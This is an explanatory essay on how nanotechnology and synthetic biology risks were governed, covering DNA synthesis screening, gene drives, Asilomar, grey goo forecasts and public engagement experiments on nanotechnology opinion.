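# What nanotechnology and synthetic biology risk governance got wrong and right

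## The two technologies, the fears about them and the tools used to govern them

Nanotechnology is the making and use of materials and devices with structures measured in nanometres (billionths of a metre). Synthetic biology is the design and construction of genes, cells and organisms, often from DNA that a company makes to order. From about 2000 both fields attracted public funding and alarm, and governments, companies, scientists and campaigners tried to set rules for them before anyone had seen much harm. Rules usually come later, as with asbestos and lead paint, where most came after people had fallen ill. Regulators of the two new fields had to work from forecasts, animal tests and analogies, and people still disagree about which of their efforts made any difference.

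### Nanomaterials and molecular manufacturing

An engineered nanomaterial is a material deliberately made with structures of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, a size at which its properties can differ from those of the bulk substance. (A sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick.) Soot and volcanic ash also contain particles this small, but those particles are not made deliberately.

Much of the difference comes from surface area, because chemical reactions happen at surfaces. A cube one centimetre on a side has six square centimetres of surface. Cutting it into cubes ten nanometres on a side gives the same mass 600 square metres, a million times as much. Quantum effects account for other differences, such as crystals of the same semiconductor glowing in different colours depending on their size. Manufacturers use such properties in everyday products. Titanium dioxide particles in sunscreen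 block ultraviolet light without leaving a white film, and silver particles in sports socks kill bacteria.

These materials are useful because they behave differently as very fine particles, but this also means that a safety test on the coarse powder may not hold for them. Carbon nanotubes, which are thin, often long cylinders of carbon atoms, caused the most concern because some kinds resemble asbestos fibres in shape. The fear is about dose, which depends on how much of the dust a worker breathes in, and about how much damage a given amount does. Toxicologists know how to investigate such questions, although the answers may take years.

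Molecular manufacturing is a different technology, in which programmable machines would build products atom by atom. The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, but nobody has achieved it. It raised fears of cheap weapons, economic upheaval and, most famously, self-copying machines that consume the living world ("grey goo"). There were no samples to test or factories to inspect, so the debate centred on whether the machines were possible at all.

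People used "nanotechnology" to mean both materials such as nanotubes and hypothetical self-copying machines, which confused the public debate for years. Work on the risks of one does little to help with the other. For example, a limit on nanotube dust in workplace air does nothing about self-copying machines.

### Synthetic biology and made-to-order DNA

Genetic engineers have moved existing genes between organisms since the 1970s. Synthetic biologists also design new DNA sequences, or alter existing ones, and have them built. DNA is a chain made from four kinds of chemical unit, which biologists write as four letters. A customer sends a supplier a file of these letters, and the supplier makes short strands chemically, joins them into longer ones and ships the result. The customer doesn't need to have ever handled the organism the sequence came from.

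The security fear comes from that last point. Anyone who wanted a dangerous virus once had to find or steal a sample. In 2002, researchers in New York State showed another way to get one by assembling working poliovirus from chemically made DNA, using the published sequence. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) treats that experiment as the demonstration that gene synthesis was a dual-use technology, meaning one intended for good ends that could also cause harm. It reports that by the mid-2000s private developers had written screening software that gene synthesis companies could adopt voluntarily.

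Made-to-order DNA also offered regulators something that nanomaterials did not: a chokepoint, meaning a step that most users of a technology must pass through and that few suppliers control. The chokepoint is not permanent, though. Benchtop synthesizers, machines that print DNA inside a laboratory, let a user bypass the commercial suppliers, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is an American non-profit organisation that also works on biological threats.)

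### Gene drives

A gene drive is a genetic element that passes to more than the usual half of offspring, so it can spread through a wild population. *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016), an expert report from the US National Academies, mentions natural drives in nematodes and plants, and says biologists have tried for more than 50 years to use drives against pests. In 2003 the geneticist Austin Burt proposed spreading modified genes through a mosquito population with natural elements that cut DNA and copy themselves into the gap. The National Academies credit that proposal, along with earlier work and better molecular tools, with strengthening the field. The gene-editing tool CRISPR then made such drives far easier to build. *Gene Drive Briefing Slides Final* (2017), a summary of the report, gives two potential uses: reducing a population's numbers, or changing its genetic characteristics,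 for instance so that mosquitoes no longer carry malaria.

An animal may inherit one chromosome with the gene drive and one without. The drive contains instructions for an enzyme that cuts the other chromosome at the matching place. The cell repairs the cut using the drive-bearing chromosome as a template, which copies the drive across. The animal now has two copies and passes the drive to nearly all of its young.

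If the copying never fails, carriers survive and breed as well as other animals (no "fitness cost"), and mating is random, the share of gene copies without the drive squares each generation. An animal can pass on a drive-free copy only if it inherited two of them, because if it inherited just one, the drive copies itself over it. If the drive-free share is *q*, the chance of inheriting two drive-free copies is *q* × *q*, which becomes the new share. After *n* generations, a starting share of *q* has become *q* raised to the power 2ⁿ.

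Start with the drive at 1% of gene copies, so that *q* is 0.99:

| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with the drive (%) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 7.7 | 14.9 | 27.5 | 47.4 | 72.4 | 92.4 | 99.4 |
| Share with an ordinary neutral gene (%) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The ordinary gene stays near 1% because an animal with one copy passes it to only half of its young, which is just enough to replace that copy. Its frequency moves up or down a little by chance.

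This is why a release would be hard to reverse. While the drive is rare, its share roughly doubles every generation, so the size of the initial release barely matters. On the same assumptions, a drive that starts at one gene copy in a million still passes 99%, in 23 generations instead of nine. A clean-up that missed one copy in ten thousand would hold the drive back for only 16 generations. A drive can also spread even if it does its carriers some harm, whereas an ordinary modification that weakens them tends to die out on its own. Once a population has no unmodified copies left, people would have to bring the original form back from elsewhere or release a second drive to overwrite the first.

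Real drives spread less well than the table shows, so it is best read as an upper limit. Copying sometimes fails, and a botched repair can leave a site that the scissors can no longer cut. Carriers may breed less, and animals on either side of a mountain range do not mate at random. The National Academies caution that a drive may not reach the whole population, and that its speed depends on the mechanism, the species and the environment. Still, a border would not stop a drive that works even moderately well. *Gene drives in our future* (Collins, 2018) describes potential spread through a local population and ultimately through all the connected populations of a species. One country's release can therefore affect its neighbours, which is how gene drives came before the UN Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), the main treaty forum for them and for synthetic biology.

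### Asilomar, 1975

Many later attempts to govern technologies early took the 1975 Asilomar conference as their model. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, known as recombinant DNA, and some of them feared that altered bacteria might carry antibiotic resistance or cancer-causing genes out of the laboratory. Paul Berg of Stanford University and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to halt certain experiments until someone had assessed the risks. In February 1975 about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference grounds in California and agreed that research should continue under restrictions, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. According to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, those recommendations became the basis of official guidelines in June 1976 for researchers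 funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research. This made a norm among scientists enforceable, because a laboratory that ignored the guidelines risked losing its grants. The guidelines did not cover companies that spent only their own money.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) cites Berg's recollection that academic and industrial laboratories universally observed the pause. Berg had led the call for it, so he was not a disinterested witness. His account is still plausible, because few laboratories could do the work at the time, and a scientist who broke the pause would probably have found it hard to publish the results.

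Self-policing by scientists at Asilomar was a small part of a longer process, according to Issues in Science and Technology, which disputes the common view that Asilomar proves scientists can govern themselves. Much of the rest came from funding rules and a binding local law. On the evening of the NIH announcement, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, opened a public hearing on the research. A local review board then met in public twice a week through the autumn, under threat of a complete ban in the city if it could not agree on rules. Residents called for a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, and the ordinance that the city council passed in February 1977 went further than the federal guidelines. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that outside control stifles research.

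### The tools

The tools that later governments and campaigners used differ mainly in whether a court or regulator can enforce them. Binding law, such as a chemicals statute or the Cambridge ordinance, is enforceable, while soft law consists of unenforceable rules or norms, such as guidelines. A code of conduct, a common kind of soft law, is a written set of principles that an organisation asks researchers or firms to follow voluntarily. The European Commission recommended one for nanotechnology research in 2008.

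Funding conditions fall between the two, as they did after Asilomar. Nobody has to accept a government grant, but those who do must follow its rules. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, from the preparedness office of the US health department, says that recipients of federal life-sciences money had to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that met the framework's requirements. Under the policy that has since replaced the framework, NTI reports, violators can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

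Treaties such as the CBD and its Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety bind the countries that join them, but there is no court to punish a country that falls short. Both take a precautionary approach, which means acting against a possible serious harm before the evidence for it is complete. Their members have disagreed for three decades about how much precaution is sensible. *International synthetic biology policy developments and implications for global biodiversity goals* (2025), a review by employees of the chemical company BASF, argues that the CBD forum has focused almost exclusively on precaution and neglected the benefits that the treaty text also recognises. BASF has a commercial interest in that argument, but the review is right about the text, which provides for both safety measures and access to biotechnology.

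A moratorium is a halt to an activity for a set time or until stated conditions are met. Vermeer distinguishes it from a ban, which people presume to be permanent, and sorts moratoria by who imposes them: a legislature, another part of government or scientists themselves. Unlike some later proposals, Berg's letter asked for a pause with a clear end point, and the conference that would decide whether to end it followed within a year.

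Other tools gather information and leave the decision to someone else. A foresight exercise is an organised attempt to anticipate a technology's likely effects. Public engagement brings citizens into the discussion through panels, hearings or workshops. Anticipatory governance is a programme that combines foresight and public engagement with social scientists who work alongside laboratory researchers, in the hope of steering a technology while its design can still change. A reporting scheme asks or orders firms to tell a regulator what they make, in what amounts, and what they know of the hazards. The scheme itself restricts nothing, so its value depends on whether firms answer and whether the regulator acts on the answers.

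DNA synthesis screening is the most concrete tool. Sellers of made-to-order DNA compare the ordered sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009) gave the purpose as reducing the risk that people "with ill intent" exploit the trade. Screening began as soft law. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, traces how it moved in the United States from voluntary industry practice to executive and legislative action, and names industry support for codified rules as one cause.

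### How to tell whether a tool worked

A rule can exist on paper and do nothing. A hazard can also shrink for reasons that no regulator had a hand in, for instance because a product failed to sell. Four questions help to keep such cases apart:

1. Did anyone adopt the mechanism?
2. Did the people it addressed follow it?
3. Did their conduct change because of it?
4. Did the hazard, or people's exposure to it, fall?

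Adoption is easy to establish from statutes, treaty decisions and lists of signatories, and many favourable accounts of soft law cover nothing beyond it.

Finding out whether people followed a rule requires audits, counts of the reports filed, or test orders that check a seller's screening from outside. Surveys also help, but people tend to overstate their own good behaviour, and those who care about a code are more likely to answer questions about it.

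The question about conduct is harder to answer because it requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. If the only firms that sign a code are those that already met its requirements, every signatory will comply but the code will have changed nothing. A mechanism counts as a constraint only if people did something they probably would not have done without it. The best evidence comes from experiments that expose some groups to a mechanism and not others. The next best comes from comparing the same firms before and after a rule, or places with and without one. Detailed case histories can also serve as evidence if they record what someone had planned to do before the rule was introduced.

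The evidence on hazard and exposure is physical and comes from toxicology, measurements of workplace air, and surveys of wild populations. Such evidence exists for nanotube dust but barely exists for a deliberate epidemic. The only observation available is that no such epidemic has yet come from synthetic DNA, and a disaster that rare might not happen for decades with or without rules.

Researchers can change their conduct and the danger can still grow. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission, and some journals did hold papers back. According to *Issues in Science and Technology*, the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov noticed how few fission papers the *Physical Review* now carried, took this as confirmation that a weapon was possible, and pressed Moscow harder to act. Szilard's scheme does reasonably well on the first three questions and badly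 on the fourth.

Asilomar has a better record, but there too the evidence is weaker on outcomes. Scientists adopted the pause, apparently kept to it, and put off experiments they could otherwise have done. It is much less clear whether they averted any harm. The feared outbreaks never came, even after the NIH relaxed its rules in the following years, which suggests that the hazard was smaller than the organisers had thought.

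### Timeline, 1975 to 2026

- **February 1975:** The Asilomar conference agrees on restrictions for recombinant DNA research.
- **June 1976:** The NIH issues guidelines for the researchers it funds.
- **February 1977:** Cambridge, Massachusetts, passes its own ordinance.
- **1986:** Drexler publishes *Engines of Creation*.
- **December 1993:** The CBD enters into force, 18 months after it opened for signature at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro.
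- **2000:** The United States announces its National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme.
- **2002:** Researchers report the synthesis of poliovirus.
- **2003:** Burt proposes gene drives for mosquitoes. The Cartagena Protocol enters into force in September.
- **2004:** Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering recommend that regulators treat nanoparticles as new substances.
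- **2006:** Britain opens a voluntary reporting scheme for nanomaterials.
- **2008:** The US Environmental Protection Agency opens a similar scheme, and the European Commission recommends its code of conduct.
- **November 2009:** The US health department publishes draft screening guidance for DNA sellers.
- **2013:** France starts a compulsory register of nanomaterials.
- **2016:** The National Academies publish their report on gene drives.
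- **December 2022:** The CBD's members adopt a global biodiversity plan, the first with a target on biosafety.
- **April 2024:** The White House makes screened DNA purchases a condition of federal life-sciences funding. An executive order of May 2025 tells agencies to revise or replace the framework.
- **July 2026:** The White House issues a policy on high-risk life-sciences research. The NIH director, whom Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes, describes some categories of research as too risky to pursue.
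- **31 October 2026:** The CBD's members close a conference in Yerevan with nearly 50 decisions. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) lists synthetic biology among the subjects.
- **5 November 2026:** The White House replaces the 2024 screening framework with a policy that adds federal testing and penalties. It takes full effect in October 2027 and, as NTI notes, still covers only those who take federal research money.

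## Forecasts of harm compared with what happened

The best-known forecasts about nanotechnology concerned machines that copy themselves, and every predicted date that has passed was too early. A less dramatic forecast from 2004, that inhaling loose nanoparticles might harm people, was much more accurate. Forecasts about the misuse of biology are harder to judge, partly because some forecasters didn't define clearly what would count as a correct prediction.

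### Self-copying machines

Drexler described "assemblers", molecular machines that would guide chemical reactions and could build more of themselves. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) reprints the passage of *Engines of Creation* in which artificial "bacteria" out-compete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Drexler wrote that such machines could easily be unstoppable, "at least if we make no preparation".

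Drexler's circle mostly avoided giving dates. Drexler co-founded the Foresight Institute to prepare society for the technology, and according to its *Changing the world with a nanofabricator that could make anything*, the clearest statement of the first decade was planning advice he gave in 1994. He advised people counting on the benefits to plan on it taking 20 years, and people afraid that a competitor would get there first to plan on 10. These aren't quite predictions, since a cautious planner assumes that benefits will come late and threats early.

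Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made a bolder forecast. Physicists had once persuaded him that nanotechnology wouldn't work any time soon. Then, in the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit parts, had become practical. Joy concluded that the breakthrough to assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years", which was a long jump from molecules that switch a current to machines that build things.

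The Foresight Institute's article, which dates from about 2018, also records later forecasts by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the science historian James Burke:

| Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1994: plan on 10 years for a competitor's machine, 20 for the benefits | 2004 and 2014 | No such machine |
| Joy, 2000: molecular electronics becomes enormously lucrative | 2010 | Silicon kept the market |
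| Joy, 2000: breakthrough to assemblers | 2020 | Did not happen by then |
| Kurzweil, 2005: advanced nanotechnology makes its debut | 2025 | Did not happen by then |
| Burke, 2013: everyone owns a machine that makes almost anything, including copies of itself | 2042 | Not yet due |

In the article, James Lewis wonders whether the technology always appears to be about 20 years away. The economist Robin Hanson gives a reason for this pattern in *My Critique Of Drexler*. Drexler works out what physical law allows engineers to build, which is little help in predicting how soon they will build it.

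Laboratory work has advanced a lot since Joy wrote, though it is nowhere near a factory. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) introduced a microscope that reverses the usual setup. In an ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope, a sharp tip moves over a surface, and the user rarely knows how the atoms at the tip are arranged. In the inverted version, specially designed molecules stand on the surface and a flat silicon chip comes down towards them, so each molecule serves as both probe and tool.

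In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used an inverted-mode scanning tunnelling microscope (STM) to place carbon atoms two at a time. They knocked hydrogen off the chip to leave a reactive spot, and stripped the protective iodine atom from a molecule below it. They then brought the two together in steps of 50 picometres, less than half the length of the carbon pair. Once a bond had formed, they separated the chip and the molecule, and the carbon pair stayed on the chip. Each new pair required a fresh molecule. Their main demonstration was an X of 18 carbon atoms, built at four degrees above absolute zero.

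Between 84% and 97% of attempts succeeded, depending on the step. These rates are impressive for chemistry but far too low for manufacturing. At 93% per step, a run of 100 steps with no corrections would finish without an error about once in 1,400 tries, whereas Drexler's designs call for about a million operations a second with a computer's reliability. The same company's *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) also reports the removal of silicon atoms. *Mechanosynthesis*, a sympathetic newsletter article, says that none of this amounts to an assembler.

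### The argument over whether they were possible

Some scientists thought machines that handle single atoms would never be built. The most prominent was Richard Smalley, a Nobel prizewinner in chemistry at Rice University who had campaigned for a national research programme. Smalley argued in 2001 that such a machine would need several "fingers", which would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduced the exchange of letters that followed.

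Drexler replied that the fingers were a straw man. Enzymes do precise chemistry without them, he argued, and his machines would hold reactive molecules in position and push them together. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, and that chemistry in water can't make a silicon crystal or steel. Without water, he wrote, pushing molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and the reactions that worked reliably would make "a very, very short list". Drexler later told Open Philanthropy, a funder that reviewed the subject, that the phrase "atom by atom" was a technically inaccurate popularisation.

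The 2026 experiments used no water or enzymes, and mechanical motion put the carbon where the experimenters wanted it most of the time. So Smalley was wrong if he meant that precise chemistry could never come from pushing. But the remark about the short list has held up, since the published operations remove hydrogen or silicon and add small carbon units. Cowie and colleagues also found that preparing the site mattered as much as choosing the tool, which is closer to Smalley's picture of chemistry that is sensitive to conditions than to a robot arm that can be programmed to go anywhere.

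A National Research Council committee reviewed the theory in 2006. *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2006) reports that the committee found that speeds and error rates "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence", and called for experiments. Twenty years later, this looks like the soundest of the assessments.

By then Drexler had withdrawn the most frightening part of the original picture, free-living machines that copy themselves. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that molecular manufacturing does not need them. A desktop factory could make the parts for a second factory, the second could help make a third and fourth, and output would grow just as fast as with self-copying machines. The small machines inside would depend on the factory for power, materials and instructions. In *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology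 Development*, Jacobstein (2006) compares a machine taken out of such a factory to a light bulb taken out of its socket.

Grey goo would then require someone to add the abilities to forage, digest fuel and carry a full set of plans, and a manufacturer has no reason to pay for any of these. This rules out grey goo as a laboratory accident, but not as a weapon. Jacobstein still thought that a determined and sophisticated group might, with considerable difficulty, build a free-living replicator on purpose.

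### Safety rules for a technology that did not arrive

The Foresight Institute had already written rules for these machines. Twelve people, including Drexler, drafted the first version over a weekend in Monterey, California, in February 1999. Joy joined a later session in May 2000 and suggested that insurers require developers to follow the rules.

The central rule in the version the Foresight Institute then published is that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The guidelines suggest making the machines depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that doesn't exist in nature, or on instructions broadcast from outside. They also suggest encrypting the machines' plans so that any copying error would scramble them, which would keep mutants from working and the machines from evolving. The drafters declined to endorse a treaty, arguing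 that a 99.99% effective ban would leave the technology to the remaining 0.01%.

They hoped that research sponsors would adopt the rules and that a later version might become law. They were encouraged by the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA, which private laboratories had followed voluntarily. By 2006 the document had become three scorecards on which professionals, companies and governments could rate themselves from 0 to 5. Jacobstein credits the guidelines with starting a useful discussion, but admits that talk of long-term risk and regulation "made acceptance difficult".

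The case doesn't show whether self-regulation works, because nobody has a replicator and so nobody could have broken the rules about them. The comparison with the NIH also made the guidelines look better than they were. Unlike the Monterey group, biologists in 1975 had experiments they wanted to run right away and a funder that could cut off their money.

### Loose nanoparticles

*Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), a joint report by the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, identified an immediate need for research on how nanoparticles affect health and the environment, and recommended controls on exposure. Its concern was with "free" particles and nanotubes, which can become airborne and be inhaled, and much less with those fixed in products such as tennis rackets or computer chips. It gave priority to workplaces because workers would be exposed to free particles first.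 The report dealt with grey goo in an annex and found no evidence that anyone was close to building the self-replicating machines it would require.

The report identified where to look for harm but predicted no date or number of deaths, which made it easier to get right. Later evidence supported its choice. Animal studies found asbestos-like effects from some long, stiff nanotubes, and regulators came to set exposure limits for particular materials. The report also kept the scale of the concern modest, describing nanoparticles as one small area of the field. Forecasting was easier because the hazardous materials already existed and there was a century of knowledge about industrial dusts.

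### The trillion-dollar market

Officials weighed forecasts of harm against forecasts of benefit. When a journalist attacked federal oversight of nanoparticles in 2010, the office that coordinates the American nanotechnology programme replied that one should balance an "essentially theoretical risk" against better products, growth and jobs. Bosso (2016), in *Settling into the midstream*, notes that defenders of synthetic pesticides had used the same argument in 1947.

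The most quoted forecast was a trillion-dollar world market for nanotechnology. A 2001 report edited by Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge of the US National Science Foundation projected that the market would reach this size within 10 to 15 years, so people usually gave 2015 as the date. The total was the combined sales of whole industries that nanotechnology would affect, including about $300 billion of semiconductors and $180 billion of drugs.

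Counted that way, the forecast came true. Lux Research, a market research firm, put sales of "nano-enabled" products above a trillion dollars in 2013. But that count can include the full price of a car because of its coating, or of a phone because of its chip. In its 2012 review of nanomaterials, the European Commission valued the materials themselves at roughly €20 billion a year, and the products that relied on nanotechnology at €200 billion in 2009, with €2 trillion forecast for 2015. Even the €20 billion included a lot of carbon black, which tyre makers have used for about a century.

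The forecast could hardly have failed, because nobody had a definition of nanotechnology that could have settled whether it came true. The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering found that the activities people called nanotechnology had only their tiny dimensions in common, and so preferred the plural, "nanotechnologies". The Foresight Institute's *Foresight's Standards for Molecular Nanosystems* complains that the international standards body ISO had worked for three years without ratifying a definition. Drexler observes that interest in researchers' existing work multiplied once they relabelled it as nanotechnology. When chip makers shrank their transistors below 100 nanometres in the early 2000s, as they had long planned to, most of the semiconductor industry qualified as nanotechnology.

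### Misuse of biology by amateurs

Joy thought abuses of the new technologies were already "widely within the reach of individuals or small groups", who would need knowledge but no large facilities or rare materials. In biology, the fear was an engineered plague, and there is still no known case of one. Three other forecasts included dates.

The astronomer Martin Rees predicted in *Our Final Century* (2003) that by 2020 "bioterror" or "bioerror" would have killed a million people. The psychologist Steven Pinker bet against a version of this prediction in 2017. Covid-19 killed more than a million people in its first year, so the result of the bet depends on whether the pandemic began with a laboratory accident or an infected animal, which investigators have not settled. Even a win for Rees would not be evidence of the risk from amateurs, since the suspected laboratories are professional.

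In December 2008, a commission created by the US Congress and led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent judged that "unless the world community acts decisively", terrorists would "more likely than not" use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. It thought a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one. Terrorists carried out no nuclear or mass-casualty biological attack in those five years.

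The commission's advice on whom to watch has proved sounder. Its members considered trained biologists who turned to terrorism a greater concern than terrorists who tried to learn biology. The FBI blamed the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, on a microbiologist at a US Army laboratory. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money and scientifically trained members, had tried to make anthrax and botulinum weapons in the early 1990s and failed. Knowing the recipe evidently wasn't enough, which counts against Joy's claim that knowledge alone would be sufficient.

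The physicist Freeman Dyson was more optimistic about the spread of skills. In his 2007 essay *Our Biotech Future*, he predicted that over the next 50 years people would come to use biotechnology at home, with kits for gardeners to design roses and for pet owners to breed new lizards. Nineteen years later, his forecast is partly on track. Hobbyists can join community laboratories and buy kits for editing harmless bacteria, but home-designed lizards have not appeared. Anyone in the United States can buy a petunia that glows in the dark, though it was made by a company of plant scientists.

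In 2013, a survey of do-it-yourself biologists by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, found that few worked alone at home and hardly any had facilities for dangerous organisms. The survey would have missed people with something to hide. The spread of capability among professionals has been more worrying. In 2018, a small Canadian team reported that it had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for around $100,000. The work was far beyond a beginner's abilities but well within the means of many university laboratories.

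### Were the speculative forecasts worth the attention?

In a 2007 article called *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann gave the best-known argument against worrying about speculative harms from nanotechnology. He noticed a pattern in which writers on the ethics of nanotechnology begin with an "if", a technical possibility that may never come about, and move to a "then", a consequence that seems to demand action now. The "if" gets dropped along the way, and readers worry about a mere possibility as though it were coming. Nordmann argued that ethical concern is scarce, and that people who devote it to implausible futures have less left for existing problems.

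Joy's essay calls the breakthrough "quite likely" and, a few lines later, says humanity already runs "a grave risk" of destroying the biosphere. Bosso, who reviewed nearly 90 papers on the governance of nanotechnology, argues that early discussion focused on what was unique and revolutionary about the field, while the problems that mattered for policy were familiar ones such as pollution and workers' exposure.

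The American budget doesn't support the claim about diversion, though it can test only part of that claim. Federal spending on the environmental, health and safety risks of nanotechnology rose from $34.8 million in 2005 to $91.6 million in 2010, according to figures Bosso cites. That was only about 5% of the nanotechnology research budget, but the rest was not spent on grey goo. Drexler says the federal programme's organisers spent "not one dime" on molecular manufacturing. Andrew Maynard, who co-chaired the federal working group on environmental and health risks, recalls with a colleague in The Conversation that the early 2000s saw an emphasis on tangible problems.

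Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, complained that talk of runaway machines had hampered rational debate and drawn attention away from serious issues. His complaint carries some weight because his own book started that talk, but the issues he had in mind were research strategy and international competition, not workers inhaling dust.

Defenders of speculative ethics reply that a harm can be worth discussing even if it is improbable. The philosopher Rebecca Roache argued in 2008 that a discussion should be judged by how much good it does, and that a rule against speculation would exclude some of the most important questions. The case is strongest for irreversible harms. Societies usually learn about a technology from its early accidents, but that is too late if the first accident does damage nobody can undo. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone also amounts to an expected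 eight million deaths, and a weekend meeting of twelve people in Monterey is a small effort by comparison. The members of the CBD accepted a similar argument when they set up regular horizon scanning for synthetic biology.

The arithmetic only helps if early work is useful later, which is probably the deciding question. Most of the rules in the Foresight guidelines were for replicators, and within five years Drexler was arguing that a sensible manufacturer wouldn't build any. But in 2015 biologists engineered bacteria that die without an artificial nutrient, which is the "vitamin" idea in another field. Although they reached it through their own discipline, the result suggests that thinking about a hypothetical machine can produce safeguards that work on something real.

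### Limits of the scoring

A warning that people act on may look false afterwards. The Graham–Talent commission made its forecast conditional with the word "unless", so the absence of an attack in 2013 could mean either that the commission exaggerated or that governments heeded it. The grey goo forecast also may not have been entirely wrong. Drexler says the popular panic made molecular manufacturing a taboo subject in the United States for a decade. If funders avoided the field for that reason, the panic helped delay the machines people feared. But it can't have been the main cause of the delay, because putting even 18 carbon atoms in the right place is still hard.

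A long period without a catastrophe is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the chance of a catastrophe had been 1% every year since Joy's essay, the world would still have had a 77% chance of reaching 2026 without one. At 10% a year, the chance would have been about 6%. The record therefore counts heavily against a 10% annual risk but barely helps distinguish a 1% risk from zero.

A tally of famous predictions is also better evidence of which warnings catch on than of how well experts foresee danger. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, cites writers in every decade since the 1910s who feared that self-copying machines would get out of control. Most people remember only the "grey goo" warning, because the phrase is catchy and Joy had many readers. Sober forecasts that came true tend to survive only in specialist reports, and harms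 that nobody predicted are missing from any list of forecasts, including this one.

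## Experiments with citizens and laboratory researchers

David Guston, a political scientist at Arizona State University, and several colleagues designed anticipatory governance to work without a correct forecast. *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology* (Barben, Fisher and colleagues, 2008) divided it into foresight, engagement and "integration", which was the work inside laboratories. Foresight meant thinking through several plausible futures as practice for whichever one arrived.

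The case for starting early goes back to a dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980. A young technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what needs changing. By the time people know, whole industries depend on it and change is expensive. Guston's *Understanding ‘anticipatory governance’* (2013) describes the goal as a capacity, spread through society, to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible".

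In the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003, Congress directed the federal nanotechnology programme to hold regular public discussions, through means such as citizens' panels and consensus conferences. The National Science Foundation (NSF) gave the Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University (CNS-ASU) about $6 million for its first five years, starting in 2005, and also funded a sister centre at Santa Barbara.

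### What balanced information did to opinions

Surveys at the time found that the few Americans who knew about nanotechnology mostly liked it. Some researchers inferred that everyone else would come to like it as they learned more. Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, tested that idea on 1,862 Americans in December 2006.

Everyone in the online experiment read a short neutral description of nanotechnology. About 350 of them also read one paragraph on its possible benefits, such as new treatments and cheaper energy, and one on its possible risks, such as harm from inhaled materials. All participants then rated the balance of risks and benefits on a four-point scale. The researchers had also measured participants' general outlook. "Hierarchical individualists" tend to favour free markets and established authority, while "egalitarian communitarians"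 tend to resent inequality and distrust business.

| Average rating (1 = risks greatly outweigh benefits, 4 = the reverse) | Description only | With balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |

The information made no difference on average, because it moved the two groups in opposite directions. The experiment also cast doubt on the surveys. Among people who said they had heard "some" or "a lot" about nanotechnology, 81% thought that its benefits outweighed its risks, against 47% of those who had heard little or nothing. But the people who had heard more also worried less about guns, mad cow disease and gay marriage, and knowing about nanotechnology can hardly explain that. It seems more likely that some people are both relaxed about risk and keen to read about new technology.

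The final version, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology*, appeared in *Nature Nanotechnology* in 2009. The effect was small, although people often cite the paper as proof that information polarises the public. The two groups ended up about a quarter of a point apart, and both still leaned slightly towards the benefits. Some of the other contrasts were statistically weak. For example, the difference between hierarchs and egalitarians as a whole was significant only at the 10% level on a one-sided test.

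Braman and colleagues warned that nanotechnology could become a focus of political conflict, as nuclear power had. That hasn't happened, perhaps because most people never heard enough about it to take sides. Still, a Pew Charitable Trusts research brief (2009) noted that about 80% of the subjects had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology before the study, but 90% had an opinion on its risks and benefits.

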